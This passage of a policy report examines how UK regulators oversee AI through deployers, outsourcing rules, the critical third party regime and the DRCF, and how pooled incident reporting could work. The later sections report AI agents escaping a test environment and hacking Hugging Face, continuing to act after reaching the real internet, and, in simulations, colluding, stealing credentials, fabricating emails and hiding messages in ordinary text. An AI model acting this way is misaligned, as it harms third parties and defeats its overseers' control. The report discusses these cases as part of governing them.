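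The data are old and come from American courts, whereas regulators do most of the work of applying the UK's principles. A regulator can send people to find out whether a procedure works, which a judge usually cannot do. Still, a regulator with thousands of firms to supervise is as tempted as a busy judge to settle for a written procedure, because it is the easiest thing to ask for and the quickest to check.

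### Two ways to settle a dispute about a faulty car

Edelman's work shows how a rule can weaken, but it does not compare different kinds of intermediary applying the same rule. American state "lemon laws", which entitle the buyer of a persistently faulty car to a refund or a replacement, allow that comparison. California sends disputes to private forums that carmakers fund and outside companies run. Vermont lets consumers choose between a private forum and a public board, and they overwhelmingly choose the board. The governor appoints the board's five members: three citizens, a car dealer and a technical expert.

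*How Dispute Resolution System Design Matters* (Talesh, 2012) draws on 59 interviews and observation of four training sessions for California's arbitrators. The companies running the forums gave arbitrators a manual with selected parts of the law and told them to do no further legal research. Trainers warned arbitrators that questioning the parties too actively would compromise their neutrality. The trainers also discouraged arbitrators from appointing technical experts, saying this caused delay, although carmakers often brought their own experts. One company advised arbitrators to allow 20 minutes for presenting a case, after some carmakers complained that consumers were taking too long.

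None of these instructions openly favours carmakers, but a passive arbitrator helps whichever side brings repair records and an expert. Vermont's arbitrators received the full statute and thought they had a duty to ask questions. The expert on the board could tell the others when a carmaker's technical claim was wrong. The two systems also differed over remedies. California's trainers told arbitrators that they could order another repair even when the law entitled the consumer to a refund.

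Talesh, in *Institutional and Political Sources of Legislative Change* (2014), reports that between 1996 and 2007 consumers obtained a refund or replacement in 59% of cases in Vermont's public system and 30% in California's private one. Results from private forums across the country resembled California's, and consumers did better in the 13 states with a state-run alternative.

Talesh does not claim that the design of the forums caused the gap. Two states are a small sample, and both programmes refused him access to the written complaints, so he could not rule out that Vermont's consumers had stronger cases. But similar shares of cases settled before a hearing, 28% in Vermont and 30% in California, which makes it less likely that carmakers were settling the strongest claims in only one state. Together with what he saw in training, the figures are good evidence that who runs an intermediary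 matters, though they don't show how much of the 29-point difference it explains.

The history of California's private forums also fits Edelman's theory, except that a legislature took the place of the courts. Carmakers created their own complaint procedures, these became normal across the industry, and lawmakers then made some of the consumer's legal rights depend on using them. In Vermont, car dealers and consumer advocates had more influence, and the resulting bargain produced the public board. But the same bargain dropped consumers' option of suing in court, which California had created in the 1970s.

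### How intermediaries add to a rule

Brès and colleagues classify intermediation by whether it is official, meaning that a recognised authority endorses it, and whether it is formalised, meaning that written procedures specify how to do it. Both are matters of degree, and a body can move from one type to another.

| Type | Official? | Formalised? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Yes | Yes | Auditors who inspect Chinese factories for the Fair Labor Association |
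| Interpretive | Yes | No | Audit firms that advise governments on forced labour |
| Alternative | No | Yes | FracFocus, a disclosure website with close ties to the oil and gas industry |
| Emergent | No | No | Workers and their families who influenced the Rugmark scheme |

The UK's arrangement for AI is closest to the interpretive type because it leaves so much to the regulators' discretion. According to Brès and colleagues, this discretion can make a scheme easier for firms to accept, but it also lets the intermediary gain a knowledge advantage that others find hard to challenge.

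Even formal intermediaries have to use judgement, and they can use it to strengthen a rule. The Fair Labor Association's code protects workers' freedom to organise. In China, the authorities may see an independent workers' group as political opposition, so applying the code literally could put workers in danger. The association's auditors have to work out what they can safely require of each factory. They also promote International Labour Organization conventions that China has not fully ratified, pressing factories to do more than Chinese law requires.

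Intermediaries can improve the rule itself by reporting what they learn. The Marine Stewardship Council sets a standard for sustainable fishing. The auditors who certify fisheries learn how its requirements work at sea, and their experience influences the council's revisions. Inspection firms that lobby for paperwork-based rules report to rule-makers in the same way, so a rule-maker needs enough expertise of its own to tell useful feedback from self-interest.

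The Access to Medicine Index, a ranking of large drug companies, shows how an intermediary can apply pressure without legal power. It was started by a Dutch non-profit organisation with no official mandate. The index compares companies on their willingness to help people in poor countries obtain medicines, which exposes those that rank low to public criticism. Drug companies, officials and the people it was meant to help disagreed about what it should measure. Its organisers defined some criteria precisely and left others open, adjusting the balance as they consulted each side. After what researchers called "officialization struggles", the index gained official endorsement and most of those involved came to accept it. This acceptance does not establish how many more patients received medicine.

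The people a rule protects can also become intermediaries. Rugmark is a labelling scheme that aims to end child labour in carpet-making. Workers' families helped run it and made clear that good schools mattered more to them than some of the workplace rules. Rugmark expanded its work on education as a result, which a distant rule-maker might never have thought to do.

FracFocus shows how an unofficial intermediary can establish itself before regulators act. Energy companies use the website to disclose the chemicals they pump underground when fracking for oil and gas. It appeared before most US states required disclosure, so it had no competitors, and it looked like a government website. By the time Brès and colleagues wrote, 22 of the 24 states with disclosure rules had endorsed it, despite serious flaws that limited what citizens could do with the information.

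### A bank applies "appropriate transparency"

*Working Law* (2016), Edelman's synthesis of her theory, left open when a largely symbolic procedure might become effective. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on the book, identifies this as a question for future research. The cases above suggest that the answer depends on how vague the rule is, who selects and pays the intermediary, whether the regulator can check for itself, and whether the people the rule protects have a voice. Most of this evidence comes from individual cases, so nobody can yet say how much each condition matters.

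In the earlier example, a bank's AI summary of a loan application left out a repaid debt. The bank could respond to the UK's principle of "appropriate transparency and explainability" by publishing a webpage saying that it may use AI to support its decisions, appointing a transparency officer and filing the supplier's technical documents. Alternatively, it could tell every rejected applicant that AI had summarised her application, show her the summary and invite her to correct it. The bank could describe either approach as "appropriate", but only the second would reveal the mistake.

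Because the word is vague, the bank makes this choice until someone narrows the meaning. But vague wording does not always produce a weak result. Vermont's lemon law contained terms as open as California's, including "substantial impairment", and the board handled this by having a dealer and ordinary citizens argue over what they meant. Adding detail can also backfire. If a regulator required a 500-word statement on every bank's website, it could check compliance in a minute, but applicants would learn almost nothing. The regulator would do better to specify what an applicant must be able to do, such as see the summary before the decision becomes final.

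Who writes the details also matters. If a banking association drafted a model policy, its members would have reason to prefer the webpage because it is cheaper. But associations sometimes set demanding codes for their members, as the chemical industry has tried to do with its Responsible Care programme. The bank might instead pay a consultant to certify its transparency. The consultant's professional reputation offers some protection against undue leniency, but experiments on auditors give reason not to rely on it. Vermont addressed the problem by having a public official appoint people with different interests, at the state's expense.

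In this case, the UK comes closest to meeting the condition of independent checking. California's regulators could monitor the private forums but told Talesh that they had little power to change them. The FCA has more power over a bank. It could demand the files of 50 rejected applicants, compare each summary with the original documents and read what the bank had told the applicant. If it asked only whether the bank had a transparency policy, it would repeat the mistake of the judges in Edelman's study.

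Rejected applicants have the least say, even though they are the most likely to notice an error. Data protection law already lets an applicant ask for her personal data, which would probably include the summary, but she would first have to suspect something was wrong. A consumer group could help by testing the bank's explanations on people who had been refused loans. Brès and colleagues found that intermediaries with ties to a rule's beneficiaries tend to serve its purpose best. They also report that campaigners, investors and unions working together on European corporate accountability rules had trouble agreeing on an agenda, and that business-oriented intermediaries at first hampered them.

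With only the principle to guide it, the bank would probably publish the webpage. It would choose and pay its own advisers, and the principle does not require it to consult any applicants. The FCA could still use its existing powers to request the 50 files, and the bank would have to explain why none of the rejected applicants had seen the summary that helped decide their case.

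## What a sector regulator can require when the model was built elsewhere

Suppose the FCA asks the bank for those 50 files and finds that six of the AI summaries left out something important. It can give orders to the bank, but it usually has to go through the bank to get anything from the company that trained the model.

### Why most remits stop at the deployer

Parliament usually defines a regulator's remit by listing activities. A firm needs permission under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 to accept deposits, arrange mortgages or advise on investments, and most of the FCA's rules bind only firms with that permission. Medical device law applies to whoever sells a product for a medical purpose, and online safety law covers certain kinds of internet service. Selling access to a model that can write, translate and summarise is not on any of these lists. A developer can therefore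 supply a whole sector without coming under that sector's regulator.

A regulator has good reasons to start with the deployer. The bank decides whether to use AI for loans, deals with the applicant and has the money to compensate her. It also has offices and a licence in the UK, whereas an order against a developer with neither may be hard to enforce even where the law applies. Holding a company responsible for what it buys often works. A carmaker is responsible for the brakes on its cars, so it tests them, writes a specification for the supplier and changes supplier if they fail. A bank that buys access to a general-purpose model may struggle to do any of these.

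### Developers who come within a remit anyway

A developer's own conduct can still bring it under a regulator, though each route covers only certain harms.

| Regulator | Main statute | A developer comes within the remit if it... | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | carries on a regulated activity, such as advising on investments | Harm to consumers and markets |
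| Bank of England, jointly with the FCA | The same Act, as amended in 2023 | supplies financial firms and the Treasury designates it as critical | Disruption that threatens financial stability |
| MHRA | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | sells software under its own name for a medical purpose | Injury to patients and users |
| ICO | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | decides how to use personal data, including in training | Misuse of personal data |
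| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | runs a search engine, a pornography service or a service on which users share content | Illegal content and content harmful to children |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition Act 1998; Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | abuses market power or treats consumers unfairly | Weak competition and consumer losses |

The ICO can regulate an earlier stage of a model's development than other regulators can, because developers train models on text and images that include personal data. The UK GDPR also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour. Enforcement can take years, however. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that had built a facial recognition database from online photographs, more than £7.5 million. A tribunal decided in 2023 that the ICO had no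 jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal did not overturn that decision until October 2025.

The ICO has less power over the developer once another organisation is using the model. When the bank sends the model an applicant's file to summarise, the bank normally remains the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data. The developer, if it handles the file at all, is normally a "processor", which has narrower duties, mainly to follow the bank's instructions and keep the data secure. The bank is therefore primarily responsible if the summary is inaccurate.

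Ofcom's powers can cover a model in one service but not in another. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X, where people had used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. X lets users share content, so the Online Safety Act clearly applied to it. But Ofcom said in February that the Act did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone version of Grok, which X's sister company xAI ran. The Information Commissioner's Office could investigate both companies because the images involved personal data. Also in February, ministers promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

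The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose detailed requirements on a company with entrenched power in a digital market, even if the company has done nothing wrong. In October 2025 it designated Google's general search service for this purpose. The designation covered the AI summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant. The CMA's aim is fair competition, so it could make Google treat publishers better, for example, but it would struggle to justify ordering Google to test a model for dangerous abilities.

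In medicine, a regulator's remit can cover a product without covering the model it is built on. In 2025 guidance on tools that transcribe and summarise consultations, NHS England said that summarising with generative AI was likely to make a product a medical device. The company selling such a tool to a hospital would then answer to the MHRA as the manufacturer and have to assess the risks of every component, including a model it had bought in. The model's developer would normally have no such duties.

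The FCA faces a newer problem because customers can bypass regulated firms. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned, reports that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Few of them realise that the formal routes to compensation will not apply. Because the FCA regulates activities, a chatbot could influence pensions and mortgages on a large scale without clear oversight. The review recommended that the FCA "secure and adapt" its perimeter, the boundary of what it regulates. According to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*, this would begin with a review, within three to six months, of general-purpose models operating outside the perimeter. The FCA's board decides whether to adopt the recommendation.

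### Pressure through outsourcing rules and contracts

For most uses of AI in finance, regulators have to work through the regulated firm, which can hand work to a supplier but remains responsible for it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, expects a bank that outsources an important service to have a contract that lets the bank and its regulators obtain information and carry out audits. It also expects the bank to have a plan for leaving the supplier. The contract gives the regulator indirect access to a company it does not regulate.

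Banks must also manage the risk that a model is wrong. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England's reply to Parliament's Treasury Committee, cites principles on model risk that the PRA issued for banks in 2023. They apply to any technology, and one of their central requirements is independent validation, in which someone who did not build a model checks whether it works. A bank's own statisticians can do this for a credit-scoring model whose workings they can inspect, but they can usually test only the outputs of a language model bought from another company.

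Testing outputs is still useful, but it can easily miss rare faults. If the model left out an important fact in 1 summary in 500, a sample of 50 summaries would have only about a 10% chance of including one of the faulty ones (1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.095). The bank would have to check about 1,500 summaries to have a 95% chance of finding one. A large bank could do that, but it would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model.

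A 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA suggests that many firms know little about the AI they buy. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of all the AI systems in the survey and 53% of those that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. Among respondents, 77% reported deep knowledge of the systems they had built themselves, but only 24% said the same of systems from outside suppliers. For those supplied systems, 81% relied on contracts and the seller's assurances.

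So a firm often satisfies the regulator by repeating what its supplier has told it. Among respondents, 54% reported difficulty applying model risk principles to suppliers' models, and 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on using outside AI. DIGIT also reports that 94% of firms completing the full survey had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half carried out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Edelman found the same gap between visible policies and working checks in American employment law. The regulators warn that the survey describes the firms that took part and is not a comprehensive assessment of the sector. It does not cover hospitals or schools.

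Contracts could close some of this gap. A bank might ask the developer for test results, notice before a model is changed or withdrawn, prompt warning of known faults, and a share of the cost if the model causes a loss. Whether the bank gets these terms depends on how much the developer wants its business. In the survey, the ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of all systems, and almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer. A global bank may be able to negotiate, but a small building society will probably have to accept standard terms or go without the model. It could threaten to switch, but few other developers offer frontier models and their terms may be similar.

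Breeden describes a Shared Responsibility Model from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry group of financial authorities and companies that has tried to spare each firm from negotiating alone. It sets an agreed baseline for dividing the management of security risks between AI suppliers and financial firms. The baseline helps a small firm know what to ask for, but it does not oblige the supplier to agree.

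Public bodies can apply similar pressure when they buy AI. NHS safety standards require the maker of a health IT system and the hospital installing it to assess the clinical risks separately. A product maker that wants the contract has reason to press the model's developer for evidence. But the developer may decide that the NHS is too small a customer to justify changing the model, or it may add a safeguard only to the NHS version. Central government has more buying power, but it also wants early access to the best models, which weakens any threat to go without them.

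### Nine critical third parties, none of them a standalone AI developer

In finance, Parliament has given regulators a way around the problem of weak customers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, had monitored firms' dependence on a few suppliers since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on cloud companies could endanger financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 allowed the Treasury to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it.

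Designation lets the Bank, the PRA and the FCA deal with the supplier directly. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, they can require it to test its response to severe scenarios, assess its own compliance, submit to expert reviews and report incidents to regulators and affected firms. They can also make and enforce rules for these suppliers. As a last resort, they can bar a supplier from serving financial firms, though this would be awkward to carry out because the Treasury designates suppliers that banks can't do without.

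The Treasury designated its first critical third parties in July 2026: Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. On 17 November it added BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The nine include no company whose main business is developing general-purpose models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models, but the Treasury designated the subsidiaries that provide their cloud services.

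That difference matters because oversight covers only the "systemic services provided to the financial sector", in the words of the Treasury's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). If a bank used a model through a designated company's cloud, the regulators could examine whether the cloud service would survive a cyberattack or power failure. They would have a much weaker basis for asking how the parent company had trained the model.

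In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. Breeden replied in April that an AI supplier could qualify if the failure or disruption of its service would threaten financial stability. The committee welcomed the first designations and said the government might later need to consider specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

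The case for waiting is that banks may not yet depend on any one developer as they do on the big cloud companies. The three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships in the 2026 survey. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the top three's share of model suppliers at 44%, but that figure is two years old, and adoption and the market have changed since. Regulators should soon have better evidence, because firms must report more detail about their suppliers from 2027 (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*).

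Designating a developer would help most if its service stopped working. The regime would be harder to apply to a model that kept running but left repaid debts out of loan summaries, because it concerns failure and disruption, and nothing would appear to have failed. Regulators could argue that a service giving wrong answers to every bank at once counts as disrupted. Even if they won that argument, their authority would rest on the danger to finance, so harm to patients from the same fault would not give them grounds to demand a change.

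### What the financial authorities asked of firms in May 2026

On 15 May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They judged that frontier models could already do more in cyber security than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. Attackers who used the models would be more dangerous to financial firms, and the authorities expected the risk to grow as developers released more capable ones.

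They told firms that boards and senior managers should understand these risks well enough to set a strategy, and should consider spending, outdated systems and insurance. Firms should find and fix more weaknesses, and do so faster, using automation where appropriate. They should also keep track of the outside software in their networks, including open-source code, control who can access their systems, consider AI-enabled defences and be ready to recover quickly from an attack.

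A bank that follows this advice will be safer whichever model an attacker uses. The authorities added in a footnote that they intended only to bring existing expectations together, not to introduce new ones. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) still reads the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. A bank that ignored the statement and then suffered an attack would struggle to argue that it had managed its risks properly.

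The authorities asked nothing of the companies that build the models. As financial regulators, they have no general power to make a developer test a model's hacking abilities, delay its release, restrict who can use it or give banks an early warning. In the statement's passage on third parties, they tell banks to manage the risks that suppliers bring. They therefore treat the arrival of more capable models as an event outside their control that banks should prepare for.

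### What sector regulators know that a developer does not

Much of the harm from AI depends on where and how people use it, and sector regulators have ways of finding that out. Oversight of deployers is therefore not a poor substitute for oversight of models. A developer may see that a bank uses its model heavily without knowing whether the bank is using it to draft emails or decline mortgages. In the 2026 survey, 80% of firms answering the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. A regulator can use such figures to decide where to look first.

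Sector regulators can also turn this knowledge into practical guidance. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision of firms and from schemes in which firms test AI with its oversight. Breeden reports that the PRA has discussed explainability, validation and monitoring with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms it regulates, and that the Financial Policy Committee has asked for further work on AI agents in payments and markets. A general AI regulator would need years to build the same knowledge of finance, and would then have to do the same for medicine, policing and schools.

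Mills concluded that the FCA's framework was sound, and said that respondents to the review wanted clarity about existing rules and had not asked for a different system. But Mills had helped build the Consumer Duty, one of the main parts of that framework, and regulated firms have an obvious interest in keeping rules they already know how to follow.

Mills did warn that shared reliance on similar models could spread a failure rapidly through the financial system. The Treasury Committee had accused the Bank more broadly of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden rejected this, pointing to the Bank's monitoring, guidance and work on scenarios. These help the Bank understand the risk, but unlike the regime for critical third parties, they don't let it change a model.

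### The human rights committee's two complaints

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, took a much harsher view of the UK's approach. It had spent over a year on the subject, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions with academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI.

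One of the committee's complaints was that the law was "patchy and confused", with many regulators each responsible for some harms from AI and no single body coordinating them. Some people would therefore suffer harm and have no way to obtain redress. The regulators' own evidence to the inquiry about the limits of their powers supports this.

The other complaint was that developers pass liability on to deployers. The law usually makes the deployer liable to the person harmed, and the contract then limits what the deployer can recover from its supplier. Suppose the bank must pay £2 million to wrongly rejected applicants, and its contract caps the supplier's liability at the past year's fees of £200,000. Even if the model caused every error, the bank would bear at least 90% of the cost. The supplier may have a similar contract with the developer, and then even less of the cost would reach the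 company that could retrain the model.

Better coordination would not solve this second problem. If the FCA, the ICO and the MHRA shared everything they knew about a faulty model, they might identify the cause sooner, but combining their remits would not give them a power that none of them has. The Joint Committee on Human Rights therefore asked for a dedicated AI bill as well as a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions for companies that damage people's rights.

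Not all of the committee's examples support placing duties on developers, though. It heard about AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and scanned faces in public places without consent. In each case, an institution chose to use the technology on people who had little say. A better model might have made fewer mistakes, but the institution would still have had to decide whether to use it. The committee's remaining example, deepfake sexualised images of women and girls, makes a stronger case for duties on developers, because a developer can build in safeguards that affect every user.

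### Who could have questioned OpenAI about Hugging Face

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. She also asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments from frontier companies were sufficient.

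Her question about reporting has no simple answer in UK law. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so regulators had no separate deployer to pressure.

The ICO would have had the best claim to act if the agents had reached the personal data of people in the UK. If UK data protection law covered Hugging Face's handling of that data, the company would normally have had 72 hours to report the breach. The ICO could also have demanded information from others, including OpenAI, while it investigated. But if the agents had taken only software or models, the ICO would have had no grounds to act. It also could not have told OpenAI how to contain its agents in general, because its orders must concern the handling of personal data.

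Cyber security law was not much more help. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services and some online companies to report serious incidents, and ministers set out to widen them through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The duty to report falls on the organisation that suffers the incident. Hugging Face might have had to report the attack if the regulations had covered it, but the fact that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack would not by itself have required OpenAI to report it.

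The police can investigate hacking under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 if it has a significant link to the UK. The main offence requires that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI intended the intrusion, prosecutors would have trouble finding a defendant. The police could have forced people to hand over evidence, but their investigation could not have ended with an order to redesign the tests.

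The other regulators had even fewer grounds to act. The agents were not medical devices, Ofcom's duties concern content, not break-ins, and the CMA would have needed to show some harm to competition or consumers. OpenAI was not a critical third party. If it had been, the financial regulators could have demanded a report if the incident had disrupted its services to banks, but they might not have been able to demand one for an escape from a test that left those services running. AISI could have asked OpenAI for an explanation, but OpenAI could have refused.

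So no UK body had clear authority to make OpenAI report the incident simply because its agents had escaped, or to make it improve containment before testing them again. If a British bank had been running the same agents, the FCA could have demanded a full account from the bank and told it to switch them off.

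## How regulators pool expertise and incident reports across sectors

If a British bank's agents had escaped and the FCA had obtained a full account, a hospital running the same agents would have needed to know how they got out, and so would the regulator that inspects hospitals. Three UK bodies could pass such information from one sector to another: the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a central risk function inside government, and AISI. None of them has its own powers over developers, and none is the single coordinating body that the Joint Committee on Human Rights found missing.

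### Four regulators in a voluntary forum

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom founded the DRCF in July 2020, and the FCA joined the following year. The DRCF (2026) describes itself as "a voluntary forum for collaboration". Its members pay for a small core team. In the DRCF's *Call for Views*, which closed in November 2025, the regulators asked for evidence on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They explained that the forum "is not a standalone legal entity" and that anything sent to it counted as sent to each member.

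The forum therefore cannot inspect, license or fine anyone. Each member acts under its own statute, and those statutes restrict what members may tell one another. Financial services law, for example, makes it a crime for FCA staff to disclose confidential information about a firm except by routes that Parliament has allowed, and the other three members are under similar rules. One route allows disclosure to help another public body do its job, but someone has to check that each document qualifies. If the members wanted a shared file of incidents, one of them would have to host it, and the others would need legal grounds for contributing.

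Most of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's output is research and advice. Its AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that opened in April 2024 with about £2 million from the government, gave firms a single informal answer to questions that fell under two or more regulators' remits. A later Thematic Innovation Hub brought firms and regulators together to discuss agentic AI. Participating firms said that data protection rules could take a long time to work through, and that start-ups and sole traders in particular needed clearer guidance.

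The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (31 March 2026) shows why the four regulators might work together. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) lists some of the behaviour the paper describes: in simulations, agents fixed prices, colluded with each other, stole other users' credentials, fabricated emails and hid messages inside ordinary text. Price-fixing is a matter for the CMA and credential theft is probably one for the ICO, but a single agent might do both.

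The forum's membership is narrow for a technology used in every sector. Most of the 19 regulators that Kendall and Kyle wrote to in January 2026 are not members, including the MHRA, the Care Quality Commission and Ofsted, the schools inspectorate. In the earlier example of a model that omits exceptions from long documents, the bank's regulator is a member but the hospital's and the school's are not. The ICO could address personal data in all three settings, but not prescribing or teaching. Even the four members keep their own programmes and "are each leading their respective AI agendas", according to the DRCF's *Call for Input*, a 2026 request for evidence on consumers and AI.

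### The November 2026 letter on personal AI agents

A personal AI agent acts for an individual, for instance by comparing prices, chasing a refund or paying a bill. Its actions can easily concern all four regulators at once. Suppose an agent sees a fraudulent advertisement on a social network, recommends the product, shares the user's details with the seller and pays for it. Ofcom regulates the network, the CMA enforces consumer law against misleading recommendations, the ICO regulates the sharing of the user's details and the FCA oversees the payment firm.

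The four regulators explained how existing law applied to these products in a joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), and promised to keep working together as use grew. In a letter of 16 November, published by the DRCF (2026), they updated the Chancellor, the culture and business secretaries and the minister for AI on this work and set out what they expected of firms bringing personal agents to market.

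They were unhappy with some of those firms. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", although some companies had come forward early. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, which compares two published accounts of the letter, lists what the regulators asked for:

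- Before launch, a firm should meet its legal obligations and check whether it needs authorisation or registration.
- It should assess the risks and add safeguards, particularly against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations.
- Users should stay in control and understand the risks specific to agents.
- The agent should not undermine the resilience of the systems it connects to.
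- After launch, the firm should assess changes to the product in the same way and keep talking to regulators.

Banks and telecoms companies that make deals with agent providers also keep their existing duties to customers who act through an agent.

This coordination was useful because it gave a company planning a launch one list instead of four, before harm occurred. The letter also concerned developers more directly than most of the guidance in earlier sections, because a company such as Meta, which makes the Muse agent, may offer its product straight to consumers and so be both developer and provider. But the regulators announced no new rule, and they could not make a company wait for their approval, with limited exceptions such as the FCA's power to refuse authorisation for a regulated activity.

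A joint letter also could not determine which agents needed authorisation, because that depends on what each product does. A week later, the FCA set out its own position in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some products may need authorisation at launch and others may need it later as they change. For example, a software update might allow an agent that explains mortgages to arrange one. The FCA was mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

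Public services were another gap. Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the Government Digital Service, points out that the four regulators understandably concentrated on consumers. He knew of nobody senior in government who had published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. An agent that fills in a benefits claim wrongly could leave someone unable to pay the rent, and a forum of market and communications regulators has little say over how a benefits office should respond.

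### From a list of risks to a record of incidents

The central risk function was supposed to cover the sectors that no forum connected. In its February 2024 reply on the white paper, DSIT described a new team of specialists who would monitor AI risks across the economy. DSIT planned to consult that year on a register of those risks and to set up a steering committee of officials and regulators. The team was part of a government department and had no legal power over firms or independent regulators, so it depended on what others chose to share. The government has published little about the team's staff, budget or findings, and DSIT no longer exists.

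Regulators need a record of past incidents as well as a register of possible risks, and the incidents of summer 2026 show what they could learn from one. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, compared cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported. In some, staff had misconfigured the test environment or set the agent a task it could not complete as instructed. In others, they had told the model it was in a simulation, and it continued to act as if this were true after reaching the real internet. An organisation with only one escaped agent to examine might have blamed a careless engineer, but Narayan could compare several cases and say that standard security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

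He could make the comparison only because the organisations had noticed their own failures and disclosed them. Ministers have since begun to consider how to get reports more regularly. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they will look at how operators could identify and report serious incidents and near misses. This proposal is part of the wider debate over statutory duties. Narayan also announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving agents. He did not say how the money would be divided.

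### An illustration: one fault in ten sectors

A hypothetical fault that appears once in every 100,000 uses of a model can illustrate how much a pooled register would help. Ten sectors use the model, and each logs 50,000 uses in a month. In this example, a regulator ignores a single report as a fluke and investigates when it has two.

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing a particular number of rare events. If λ is the expected number of cases, the chance of exactly *k* cases is

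P(X = k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

Subtracting the chances of zero cases and one case from 1 gives the chance of two or more:

P(X ≥ 2) = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ)

Each sector expects 50,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.5 cases, and ten sectors together expect 5.

| Who looks at the reports | Expected cases | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| One sector regulator | 0.5 | About 9% |
| Ten regulators working separately | 0.5 each | About 61% that at least one of them sees two |
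| One pooled register | 5 | About 96% |

The 61% is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, calculated with the unrounded figure for one sector. It overstates how well separate regulators would do, because if one regulator got two reports, it would know only about its own sector, and the other nine would carry on as before unless it told them. A single regulator would need 500,000 uses, which would take ten months, to have a 96% chance of getting two reports by itself.

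Combining reports from ten sectors will produce more coincidences, in which unrelated mistakes look like one fault. To guard against this, the people running the pooled register could wait for three matching reports and still have about an 88% chance of catching the real fault within the month.

These figures assume that all ten sectors use the same version of the model, every use carries the same small risk, failures are independent, and users notice and report every case. In practice, users would not report every case. If they reported only one in five, the chance of receiving two reports in a month would fall to about 26% for the pooled register and about 5% for at least one of the separate regulators. Pooling would still help, but most months would pass without an alarm. It would also add little if the fault arose mainly in one sector, for instance because only hospitals fed the model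 very long documents, since the health regulators would then receive most of the reports anyway.

Someone also has to recognise when two reports concern the same fault. Doctors in the UK have been able to report suspected side effects from medicines since 1964, through what is now the Yellow Card scheme, and they can name the drug. A bank reporting an AI error may know which summarising product it bought but not which model the product was using that day. A useful AI report would need the product, the model and its version, the date, the task and a description of the error. The bank would have to get some of this from its supplier, which is a reason to ask for it in the contract.

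### AISI as a laboratory for other regulators

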